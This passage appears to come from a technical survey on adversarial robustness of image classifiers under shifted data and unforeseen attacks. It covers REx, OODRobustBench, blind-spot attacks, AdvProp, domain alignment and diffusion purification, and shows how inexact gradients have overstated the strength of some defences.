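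Neural networks can lose most of their accuracy when an attack differs from the one used in training. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, trained a small network on MNIST images perturbed with ℓ2 PGD. It was 63.5% accurate against that attack but only 2.2% accurate against ℓ∞ PGD. A similar network trained on ℓ∞ PGD with a budget of 0.3 had 59.2% accuracy at that budget and 5.1% at 0.4.

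Attacks that use the same norm can also differ. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and it uses a different loss from PGD. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 PGD images, its accuracy against PGD could rise while its accuracy against the ℓ2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell.

### Telling attacks apart

To check that different attacks produce different distributions, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the attack behind a perturbation. They applied nine attacks to CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, always against the same adversarially trained network, and subtracted the original images to isolate the perturbations. They then retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on these perturbations. It identified the right attack for 45.1% of test images, compared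 with 11% for guessing.

The classifier confused some pairs of attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack sometimes stopped early and left the image almost unaltered, with little for the classifier to recognise. The classifier also mistook DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards an estimate of the nearest decision boundary, for PGD at the same budget of 8/255. A second classifier trained on only those two attacks gave the correct one an average probability of 63%, which suggests that their distributions differ but overlap.

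The result supports treating each attack as a domain, but it gives little evidence of how hard the domains are. A classifier could probably also distinguish random noise from a fixed random pattern, though neither reduces a network's accuracy much. Identical distributions would guarantee equal accuracy, but a network can also be equally accurate on distributions that differ. The experiment also covered only one class of images, and the classifier received the changes alone, whereas a network under attack receives them combined with photographs.

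### Training on several attacks

An obvious remedy is to train on more than one attack. Tramèr and Boneh used PGD in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and compared two objectives. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks and $A(x)$ the image that attack $A$ makes from $x$, these are

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \ell(\theta; A(x), y)\Big], \qquad L_{\max}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \ell(\theta; A(x), y)\Big]$$

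The average objective trains on every attacked version of each image, and the maximum objective trains only on the version with the highest loss. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that both have counterparts in domain generalisation. The average objective corresponds to empirical risk minimisation over the pooled domains, a simple method that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found hard to beat. The maximum objective corresponds to robust optimisation over the same domains.

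The second correspondence is only approximate. Robust optimisation over domains usually minimises the average loss on the worst domain, while $L_{\max}$ uses the worst attack for each image. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of all images and another fools it on the other half. The error on the worst domain is 50%, but an attacker who can try both attacks always succeeds. $L_{\max}$ therefore represents such an attacker better.

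In the running example, the attack that lowers a linear classifier's score the most is the same for every input, so this difference disappears. The compromise in the table minimises the larger of the two error rates. Minimising their average instead gives about 93% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack and 90% against the ℓ2 attack, because a gain on one attack can offset a loss on the other.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) proposed a third approach, multi steepest descent (MSD). It builds a single attack by taking whichever of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ moves raises the loss most at each step. Training on MSD produces one domain instead of three. In their experiments, MSD did better than both of Tramèr and Boneh's objectives.

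All three methods protect only against listed attacks, whereas a Wasserstein ball contains every change within one budget. Whether the protection extends to other attacks is the usual question of domain generalisation.

### Penalising uneven losses

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to extend the protection with risk extrapolation (REx), a method that Krueger and colleagues had designed for natural shifts. REx adds the variance of the losses across training domains to their average:

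$$L_{\text{REx}}(\theta) = L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{A}\big(\mathbb{E}[\,\ell(\theta; A(x), y)\,]\big)$$

A network with similar losses on all the training domains should also perform well when the differences between those domains are more extreme. Attackers tend to concentrate on whatever works best, so an uneven defence is limited by its weakest part.

The penalty changes how much each domain counts in training. If $L_A$ is the loss under attack $A$ and $\bar{L}$ the average over all $n$ domains, the gradient of the REx objective is

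$$\nabla L_{\text{REx}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_A \big(1 + 2\beta\,(L_A - \bar{L})\big)\,\nabla L_A$$

REx gives extra weight to domains with above-average loss. With $\beta = 10$, the value used in most of the experiments, a domain whose loss is 0.05 below the average gets no weight. If the loss is lower still, the weight is negative, so this part of the update pushes the domain's loss up. Unaltered images usually have the lowest loss, so one would expect REx to reduce clean accuracy.

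Their main version trained on clean images, ℓ∞ PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. Training began with the plain average and added the penalty once accuracy on these domains had levelled off. They then tested each network against eight attacks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, counting an image as robust only if every attack failed. These counts exclude one attack per dataset that defeated nearly every network.

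On MNIST, replacing the average objective with REx raised accuracy against the full set of attacks from 3.4% to 25.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 90.0%. Much of the gain came against a DeepFool attack with a larger budget than the one in training, where accuracy rose from 7.1% to 64.8%.

The results on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network, were closer.

| Training method | Clean images | ℓ∞ AutoAttack | Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | Four attacks that no network trained on | All nine attacks |
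|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD only | 80.8% | 44.8% | 17.4% | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| Average objective | 80.0% | 33.5% | 14.5% | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Average objective with REx | 76.8% | 43.1% | 29.6% | 27.9% | 23.5% |
| MSD | 78.6% | 42.8% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 16.5% |
| MSD with REx | 77.4% | 44.8% | 20.9% | 30.3% | 19.6% |

Ibrahim and colleagues report an improvement from 16.9% to 23.5% against the full set of attacks. The 16.9% is the result for a network trained on PGD alone, which beat both methods that trained on several attacks without REx. Adding REx made both methods more robust. But on the four attacks that no network had trained on, the average objective with REx did slightly worse than PGD training, and MSD with REx did only slightly better.

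The overall gain depends heavily on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which makes the gain hard to interpret. In this evaluation, the attack's changes had no size limit, so a thorough search should eventually fool any network. Accuracy against it therefore partly measures how often a 20-step search fails. With 30 steps and a slightly stronger search, accuracy fell to 5.3% for the average objective with REx and 2.5% for PGD training. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded this stronger version from the full set, but they report that REx also helped when they counted only changes within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

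Results on two attacks outside the ℓp norms are better evidence that the protection extends further. RecolorAdv changes an image's colours, and StAdv bends the image slightly. The average objective with REx kept 63.5% accuracy against RecolorAdv, compared with 50.5% for PGD training, and 31.8% against StAdv, compared with 12.1%.

With MSD, the benefit of REx depended on when its penalty began and when the learning rate dropped. Starting the penalty after the drop generally gave worse results. In early trials, REx did not help a network that had been trained only on ℓ∞ PGD. Training on the main version's three attacks took about eight times as much computation as training on three kinds of PGD. REx does not guarantee robustness to attacks outside the evaluation, because equal losses on a few known domains do not limit the loss on others.

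### Hundreds of robust networks on shifted data

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger collection of 706 robust networks, 187 from public sources and the rest their own. They looked at two kinds of change.

One kind of test keeps the attack the same but changes the images. The networks were tested with the usual attack on images from 23 such shifts, including new collections of photographs and 15 corruptions such as fog, blur and noise.

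In the second case, the images stay the same but the attack changes. Of the six unforeseen attacks, one used a larger budget, one used a different norm, one changed the colours, one bent the image, and two limited the change by a learned measure of how different two images look.

| Training and dataset | Average drop in robust accuracy, shifted images | Average drop, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
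| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 18 points | 18 points |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 20 points | 42 points |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet | 27 points | 22 points |

Some losses were much larger than the averages. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ networks lost 30 points under fog and 32 under reduced contrast. Under Gaussian noise they lost only 9 points on average, but one published network lost 46.

For most shifts in the images, robust accuracy before the shift predicted robust accuracy after it almost linearly. A straight line usually explained more than 90% of the variation between networks. Li and colleagues extended the lines to estimate how well a network would do if it were perfectly robust on the original data:

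$$\text{ceiling} = 100 \times \text{slope} + \text{intercept}$$

For ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10, the ceiling is 66% on shifted images and 52% for unforeseen attacks. For ℓ2 networks on CIFAR-10, it is 71% on shifted images and 35% for unforeseen attacks, and for ImageNet it is 43% and 52%.

The ceilings are low because the slopes are shallow. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, one of the strongest networks has a robust accuracy of 70.7% on the original data and averages 40.1% over the two kinds of change. A much weaker network has 43.3% and 25.0%, so a lead of 27 points on the original data shrinks to 15 on the changed data. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is about 0.1, which means that ten points of extra robustness on clear pictures yield roughly one point in fog.

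A ceiling of this kind is a forecast for current methods, not a limit on all possible ones. It comes from extending a line well beyond the data to a perfect score, which may be unreachable because some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer show the labelled class. The forecasts are least reliable for the best future networks. Li and colleagues note that the networks furthest from the lines tend to be strong ones, and that for shifts such as noise and fog, the fit gets worse when they remove weaker networks.

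Robustness is also harder to predict for unforeseen attacks than for shifted images. Robustness to one ℓp attack predicts robustness to another ℓp norm or budget fairly well, and it also predicts robustness to changes of colour. But among ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10, it had almost no correlation with robustness to bending or to one of the two perceptual attacks. Years of progress on the standard benchmark may therefore have brought little protection against these attacks.

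To find methods that beat the trend, Li and colleagues compared each network's result with the one the line predicts. If $b$ is the fitted line, the extra robustness of a network $f$ is

$$R'(f) = R_{\text{shifted}}(f) - b\big(R_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

Extra data and newer architectures helped, but most techniques exceeded the line by little or nothing. Larger networks fell further below it under unforeseen attacks, because their robustness improved much more against the original attack than against new ones.

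Three training methods beat the prediction for unforeseen attacks by 9 to 16 points. The best of them, hypersphere embedding, ranked 70th on the original data but third on shifted images and new attacks. These scores may overstate robustness, because an unusual design can make gradient-based attacks fail even when the network isn't robust, as happened with earlier defences. Testing these networks with attacks designed for them would help to show whether the gains are real.

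Li and colleagues also retested MSD with REx on CIFAR-10 and got a less favourable result than Ibrahim and colleagues.

| Training method | Original data and attack | Shifted images | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD only | 49.4% | 30.2% | 27.9% |
| MSD with REx | 43.3% | 26.2% | 26.1% |

The two evaluations measured robustness differently. Ibrahim and colleagues counted an image as robust only if it survived every attack, which favours networks that resist all the attacks about equally well. Li and colleagues averaged over attacks, so a network could offset weakness against one attack with strength against another. They also left out Carlini and Wagner's attack, which accounted for much of the earlier gain, and did not test REx with the average objective, the combination that had the best earlier score. Even so, REx did not bring the general improvement that its purpose suggests.

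On their own, methods designed for natural shifts gave almost no protection against attacks. Li and colleagues tested two leading defences against image corruption. The better one labelled 83.5% of shifted images correctly when they were not attacked, compared with 64.6% for a PGD-trained ResNet-18, but its accuracy under attack was only 1.0%, even on the original images.

### Blind spots

Robustness can disappear after a change so mild that accuracy does not move. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, took the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and altered the contrast and background of the test digits. With pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, they replaced each image $x$ with

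$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

A value of $\alpha$ just below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive $\beta$ brightens the image. People read the altered digits easily, and the network still labelled about 98% of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues then attacked the altered digits.

A change of fixed size obscures a digit more easily when the digit has less contrast, so attack success was reported both at the original budget of 0.3 and at a budget reduced in proportion to $\alpha$. For the mildest alteration, $\alpha = 0.9$ with no brightening, attacks succeeded 75.2% of the time at the full budget and 15.2% at the reduced one, compared with 9.7% on the original digits.

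Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a blank pixel is 0. During training, the attack could raise blank pixels to 0.3 at most. Lowering the contrast or adding a grey background raises them before the attack starts, so the same attack can raise them above 0.3.

| Alteration | Budget | Highest value of a blank pixel after the attack | Attacks that succeed |
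|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.15$ | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

Across the 13 combinations of alteration and budget that Zhang and colleagues report, the success rate never falls as the value in the third column rises. The network seems to have learned protection that ends just past the training budget. The alteration and the attack together move the image further from the original digit than that budget allows, so the result partly repeats the collapse between 0.3 and 0.4 in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. This is still a serious weakness, because someone with slightly grey scans would see 98% accuracy and no sign that the robustness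 was gone.

Zhang and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that adversarial training protects only the surroundings of its training images. To test it, they measured how far each test image lies from the training set. If $h(x)$ is the output of one of a network's later layers, the distance is the average over the five nearest training images:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\|h(x) - h(x_i)\|_2$$

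On CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets, attacks succeeded more often on images further from the training set. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's test images lie in blind spots, which would help explain the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. But the correlation could have other causes. For example, an image of an unusual object may be both far from the training set and hard to classify, even for a network trained on unlimited data.

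The altered digits do not fit this explanation well. They were almost the same distance from the training set as the original digits, yet most of the robustness on them was lost. Either the distance does not capture the change that matters, or the change matters only when an attack is added to it, as the pixel arithmetic suggests.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks with provable defences, including the method of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. The proofs remain valid, but they cover only the training data or distributions close to it.

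### Whether adversarial training helps under natural shift

When no attacker is present, adversarial training can make a network either better or worse on shifted data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed one way it does harm. The paper distinguishes core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. A common example of a spurious feature is the background of a photograph. A network may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass, and then miss a cow on a beach.

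They analysed linear regression with normally distributed inputs, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. If the attacker may change the input by up to $\varepsilon$ in the ℓp norm, the expected squared error under attack is

$$L(\theta) = \Big(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

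Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the squared error without an attack. Large weights increase the error under attack, and the attacker's norm determines how the formula measures their size.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious one are nearly identical in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each, and its predictions hardly change. Splitting the weight lowers the norm $\|\theta\|_q$ from 1 to 0.71 against an ℓ2 attacker and to 0.5 against an ℓ1 attacker. These attackers have to divide their budget between the two features, so the robust model uses both. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget, so the norm stays at 1 and splitting doesn't help.

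This changes if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a third of the weight has the same effect, and the ℓ∞ attacker's fixed budget has less effect. Training against ℓ∞ attacks then favours the spurious feature too.

Moayeri and colleagues tested these ideas on 20 ImageNet networks covering two architectures, two norms and five budgets. The adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, especially after ℓ2 training. On images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, their accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. It fell by more on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in people's homes. ObjectNet also changes the angle and position of objects, so that result alone cannot show that backgrounds caused the larger drop, but the direct tests of reliance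 on backgrounds support that explanation.

The running example can produce either outcome, depending on which features are spurious. A natural shift might remove the link between the label and one group of features, leaving those features as pure noise.

| Classifier | Clean data | Weak features lose their link to the label | Strong feature loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
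| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% |

Ideal ℓ∞ adversarial training finds the second classifier. It does better than the original if the weak features were spurious, but no better than guessing if the strong feature was. The attacker's budget determines which features the classifier keeps, and a feature that is hard to alter by 0.2 may not predict the label on data from a different distribution.

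In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (January 2026) worked out more exactly when the effect is good or bad. Their model has one core and one spurious feature, both normally distributed around a mean that depends on the class. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples and points to the wrong class in the rest. In the test data it agrees with the label half the time, so it is useless there. Each feature's separability measures how far apart its two classes lie relative to its noise.

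In this model, ℓ2 perturbations mostly lowered accuracy on the test data. For ℓ∞ perturbations the outcome depended on the data:

- When the spurious correlation was moderate, they improved accuracy for a wide range of separabilities.
- When the correlation was very strong, they helped if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and did harm if it was harder.

Simulations on artificial data agreed with the theory. Wang and colleagues did not test photographs, because nobody knows how to measure the separability of their features. They also simplified adversarial training to two stages, training one classifier on clean data and a second on a fixed attack against the first. Retraining once in the running example followed the same two stages, and the second classifier had 0.06% robust accuracy because the attack had reversed the weak features.

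Wang and colleagues avoid that problem in their theoretical comparison by using a budget of 0.01, which is too small to change any feature's sign because the features' means are at least 0.5. In their simulations, the simplified scheme gave results similar to those from recomputing the attack at every step. With a budget larger than some of the means, the two procedures could lead to opposite conclusions about which features a robust classifier uses.

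## Training on clean and attacked data as two domains

Training on several attacks requires a list of them. A simpler scheme treats clean and attacked inputs as two domains, and the learner can produce examples of both. This resembles domain adaptation, except that the attacked domain changes whenever the network does. Researchers have built networks that normalise the two domains separately, networks whose internal features look the same in both, and systems that turn attacked inputs back into clean ones before classifying them.

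### Separate statistics for each domain

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network on a standard scale. If $v_1, \dots, v_M$ are the values of one feature across a batch of $M$ images, the layer computes their mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ and replaces each value with

$$\hat v_i = \gamma\,\frac{v_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. At test time the network may receive one image at a time, so it uses running averages of the means and variances that it stored during training. These are right only if the test images come from the distribution that produced them.

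Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, showed that attacks make the stored averages inaccurate. Their CIFAR-10 network had 23.1% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255). Replacing the stored averages with those of the attacked batch, without retraining, raised accuracy to 46.6%. The same replacement lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.1% to 87.2%.

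This test favours the defender because every image in the batch was attacked, so the batch's averages reflected their common shift. One attacked image among many clean ones would barely change those averages. Replacing the stored averages also changes the network, so an attack computed with the stored averages would no longer target the network being tested.

Adversarial training that mixes clean and attacked images causes a related problem. If a batch is half clean and half attacked, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ and variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$, the layer computes

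$$\mu = \frac{\mu_c + \mu_a}{2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_a^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_c - \mu_a)^2}{4}$$

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and variance 2 on attacked ones. After normalisation with the mixed statistics, the clean values have mean −0.38 and variance 0.57, and the attacked values have mean 0.38 and variance 1.14. Neither domain has mean 0 and variance 1, and the next layer has to handle both distributions.

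Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, proposed this as the reason why clean images were harming their robust ImageNet networks. They tested each network with 2,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255, aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images had 20.9% accuracy under this attack, and one trained on attacked images alone had 39.2%. (Because the attack aims at a chosen class, these figures are not comparable with AutoAttack results.)

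They then gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for each domain, and shared all the other layers. After training on both kinds of image, the network had 38.3% accuracy under attack when it used the normalisation layers for attacked images. With the layers for clean images, it classified 79.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.9% for a network trained only on clean images. The stored means and variances differed considerably between the two sets of layers.

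However, a defender doesn't know whether a given image has been attacked, so they can't tell which set to use. If they always use the attacked set, they get roughly an adversarially trained network, while the clean set gives roughly an ordinary one. Choosing for each image would require a detector, which an adapted attack could evade.

Separate normalisation statistics also correct only differences in mean and variance. In the running example, the attack on the original classifier reverses what each weak feature indicates about the label, but over the two classes together the feature's mean stays at 0 and its variance at 1.01.

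### Attacked images as extra training data

If the aim is accuracy on clean images, there is no need to choose between the two sets. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, introduced AdvProp, which trains on both domains and then discards the normalisation layers for attacked images. Each training step has three parts:

1. Attack a clean batch, using the network with its auxiliary normalisation layers.
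2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main layers and on the attacked batch with the auxiliary ones.
3. Update the shared parameters to reduce the sum of the two losses.

The attacks had small budgets, from 1/255 to 4/255. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Networks larger than EfficientNet-B4 gained at least 0.6 points, while smaller ones gained at most 0.4.

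An earlier experiment in the same paper supports the idea that the two domains interfere with each other. A smaller network, EfficientNet-B3, had 81.7% accuracy after ordinary training and 78.2% after training on attacked images only. Training on attacked images first and clean ones afterwards gave 81.5%. For EfficientNet-B7, the same sequence gave accuracy 0.3 points higher than ordinary training.

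AdvProp's gains are larger on images that differ from the training data, but it does not help in every case. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (Wu, Shu and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet-50 trained with an open-source version of AdvProp.

| Test images | EfficientNet-B7, ordinary → AdvProp | ResNet-50, ordinary → AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions such as noise and blur (error score, lower is better) | 59.4 → 52.9 | 76.7 → 70.7 |
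| Photographs repainted in other styles | 21.8% → 26.6% | 7.4% → 9.0% |
| Unusually difficult photographs | 37.7% → 44.7% | – |
| Instagram filters | – | 67.2% → 69.2% |
| Black-and-white sketches | – | 24.1% → 18.0% |

The drop on sketches may be specific to that reproduction. Separate normalisation layers are probably not the cause, since Wu and colleagues also used them to fine-tune an ordinary network on PGD images, and its accuracy on sketches rose to 25.3%. Their own method, which attacks the means and variances of the network's internal features instead of the pixels, reached 27.9%. These statistics encode much of an image's style.

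AdvProp uses attacked images to learn better features for clean images. It is not a defence, since Xie and colleagues did not aim to make the final network robust.

### Making the two domains look alike

Other methods train the network to form similar internal representations of clean and attacked images. This follows from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which limits the error in a second domain more tightly when the divergence between the two domains is smaller. The divergence between the images themselves is fixed for a given attack, but a network can learn features that diverge less.

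Song, He and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, wanted to make training on FGSM images protect against stronger attacks. FGSM is cheap, but its images represent the attacked domain poorly. Their method compares the network's $k$ output scores on a clean batch and on its attacked version. With means $\mu_c, \mu_a$ and covariance matrices $C_c, C_a$, the alignment loss is

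$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{k}\|\mu_c - \mu_a\|_1 + \frac{1}{k^2}\|C_c - C_a\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute entries. Another term uses the labels. It pulls the outputs for each image, clean or attacked, towards the centre of its own class and away from the centres of other classes. They reported greater robustness than earlier training methods on four small-image datasets.

In *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2021) replaced the fixed formula with a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to detect from an image's features whether the image was attacked. The main network is trained to produce features that predict the label but don't reveal the attack to the discriminator. A discriminator can detect differences that means and covariances don't capture. They reported that the protection extended to attack types and strengths absent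 from training.

In the running example, alignment can favour robust features. The attack moves the mean of the strong feature only from $2y$ to $1.8y$, so a representation that keeps only this feature is nearly the same in both domains and still predicts the label.

But an alignment loss that ignores labels can also be zero when the network is wrong almost every time. Suppose the representation is the original classifier's score and the budget rises from 0.2 to 0.38. The attack then swaps the mean scores of the two classes, moving class +1 from 8 to −8 and class −1 from −8 to 8. Over both classes together, the attacked scores have the same distribution as the clean ones, so the formula gives zero and a discriminator cannot tell them apart, even though accuracy has fallen from 99.8% to 0.2%. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the divergence is zero but the combined error $\lambda$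 is 1, because any rule that uses only this score must be wrong on one domain as often as it is right on the other.

The class-centre term in the 2018 method would catch this failure, as would a discriminator that also receives the true label. Even then, the loss compares clean images only with images produced by the training attack, so clean and attacked features that match under FGSM may still differ under PGD.

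A stricter approach compares each image with its own attacked version, as TRADES does. In Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments, adding one such comparison, a penalty called adversarial logit pairing, to mixed training raised accuracy under attack from 20.9% to 23.0%, far less than removing the clean images did. With separate normalisation layers, the penalty lowered accuracy from 38.3% to 35.3%.

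### Mapping inputs back to the clean distribution

A defender can also change the classifier's inputs instead of the classifier itself. In *Rethinking Machine Learning Robustness via its Link with the Out-of-Distribution Problem*, Amich and Eshete (2022) put two components in front of an ordinary classifier. A detector measures how far an image's features lie from clusters of clean training features. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a translator network converts the image into a clean-looking one. Amich and Eshete set the threshold so that clean images would pass through untranslated, which left clean accuracy unchanged.

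On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 90% of FGSM images and 87% of PGD images. Amich and Eshete took this as evidence that failure to generalise out of distribution is a major cause of adversarial examples. The translator learned from 1,000 attacked images and worked better when they were paired with their originals.

They reported an average gain of about 40 percentage points over earlier defences on CIFAR-10. The figures below are for a translator trained on PGD images and show accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy.

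| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack | SPSA, a black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial training | 53.1% | 41.2% | 0.5% | 68.4% |
| Detector and translator | 71.3% | 74.4% | 49.5% | 67.6% |

Averaged over these four attacks, the lead over plain adversarial training is 25 points, about half from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The lead over a second baseline, which trains on attacks prepared against several networks, is 45 points. The other attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.2, which would be 51/255 on the usual pixel scale. An adversarially trained network would be unlikely to keep 41% accuracy against a strong attack of that size, so either the attack was weak or the budget applied to rescaled pixel values.

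More importantly, the attacks in the table targeted only the classifier, and the defence then processed the finished images. Amich and Eshete considered an attacker who tries to get past the detector, but tested this only by reducing FGSM's budget. The detector still flagged images at a budget of 0.001, and smaller changes no longer fooled the classifier. The paper reports no attack optimised against the detector, translator and classifier together.

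The result at 0.001 is odd. On the usual scale, a change of that size is about a quarter of one colour level, so saving the image would erase it. A detector that flags such images may be responding to some trace of how they were produced.

The translator may also have learned patterns specific to one attack. In the running example, undoing the original attack means adding $0.2y$ to every feature. The label $y$ is unknown, but a translator can infer it from the reversed weak features the attack leaves. Such a translator would do well until the attack changed. The CIFAR-10 translator kept 74% against PGD, the attack it had trained on, and 50% against Carlini and Wagner's.

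Amich and Eshete applied the same design to natural shifts. One translator raised accuracy on darkened CIFAR-10 images from 50.3% to 86.0%, and another raised accuracy on sharpened ImageNet images from 47.2% to 81.3%. Each translator was trained on 1,000 examples of the shift it was tested on, so this is domain adaptation. The results don't show that the translators would handle an unfamiliar shift.

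### Attacking the whole pipeline

Let $f$ be the classifier and $M$ the map that cleans its inputs. The defender deploys $f \circ M$, which is a new classifier with its own attack-induced distribution. If the attacker ignores $M$, the test measures the error of $f \circ M$ on the distribution induced by attacking $f$ alone, and this error can be far below the robust error of $f \circ M$. The classifier retrained once in the running example had the same problem. Its accuracy was 99.6% on the old attack and 0.06% on attacks against itself.

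When the attacker targets $M$ and $f$ together, they can influence which outputs of $M$ reach $f$. As with PixelDefend, $f$ may misclassify these outputs even when they look like clean images. The attacker would have no influence only if $M$ gave the same output for every permitted version of an image.

In the running example, a purifier that sets all 400 weak features to zero works because it removes what the attacker can exploit. It turns the original classifier into the strong-feature classifier and lowers clean accuracy by exactly as much as robust training did. Restoring the weak features would require knowing which way the attacker had pushed them, which depends on the label.

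### Purification by diffusion models

Recent purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, from 2022, adds a moderate amount of random noise to the input and then uses the model to remove it. The noise is supposed to mask the attack, and the model is supposed to fill in what a natural image would contain. The classifier doesn't need to be retrained, and clean accuracy stays around 90% on CIFAR-10.

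Noise can be several times larger than an attack in each pixel value and still not hide it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 in each value, more than five times the attack budget of 8/255. The noise hides the attack in any single value, but across all 3,072 values the attack has a Euclidean length of 1.74, ten times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. Someone who knew the original image and the attack could therefore tell the noised clean image from the noised attacked one almost without error.

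Experiments also suggest that diffusion purifiers do not remove much of the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) credits their robustness mainly to randomness, which makes it hard for the attacker to find a direction that works every time. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the clean input and more often smooth or redirect the attacker's change.

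Testing such a defence is difficult because a gradient attack must work backwards through dozens or hundreds of denoising steps. Storing them all takes too much memory, so early evaluations approximated the gradient. One common approximation, BPDA, runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier did nothing. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this works well enough for blurring or compression, which change an image little, but not for diffusion, which substantially alters even clean images.

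Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing each step when needed. This keeps memory use constant as steps are added but roughly doubles computing time. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 86.1% under a BPDA attack and 41.8% under an exact-gradient PGD attack. The accuracy of a purifier that uses an energy-based model fell from a reported 54.9% to 6.1%.

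Mistakes in gradient code have also made defences look stronger than they were. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.7%. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) explain that an attack on it needs second derivatives, which are disabled by default in standard software. With them enabled, accuracy fell to 25.8%, even when the defender took a majority vote over many purified copies. The appendix of *CLIPure* (2025) describes the same fault in the evaluation of its own purifier, and notes that a black-box attack could have revealed the fault by outperforming the white-box one.

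Randomness also makes it unclear how to score an image that the system labels correctly only some of the time. If each purification of an attacked image leads to an error with probability 10%, an attacker who submits the image once succeeds 10% of the time, and one who submits it ten times succeeds at least once with probability 65%. A majority vote over ten purified copies almost never fails. Published figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all at a budget of 8/255, vary with the scoring method.

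| Evaluation | Attack and scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original report, 2022 | Approximate gradients | 70.6% |
| *ADBM* (2024) | Exact gradients, averaged over many random draws | 45.8% |
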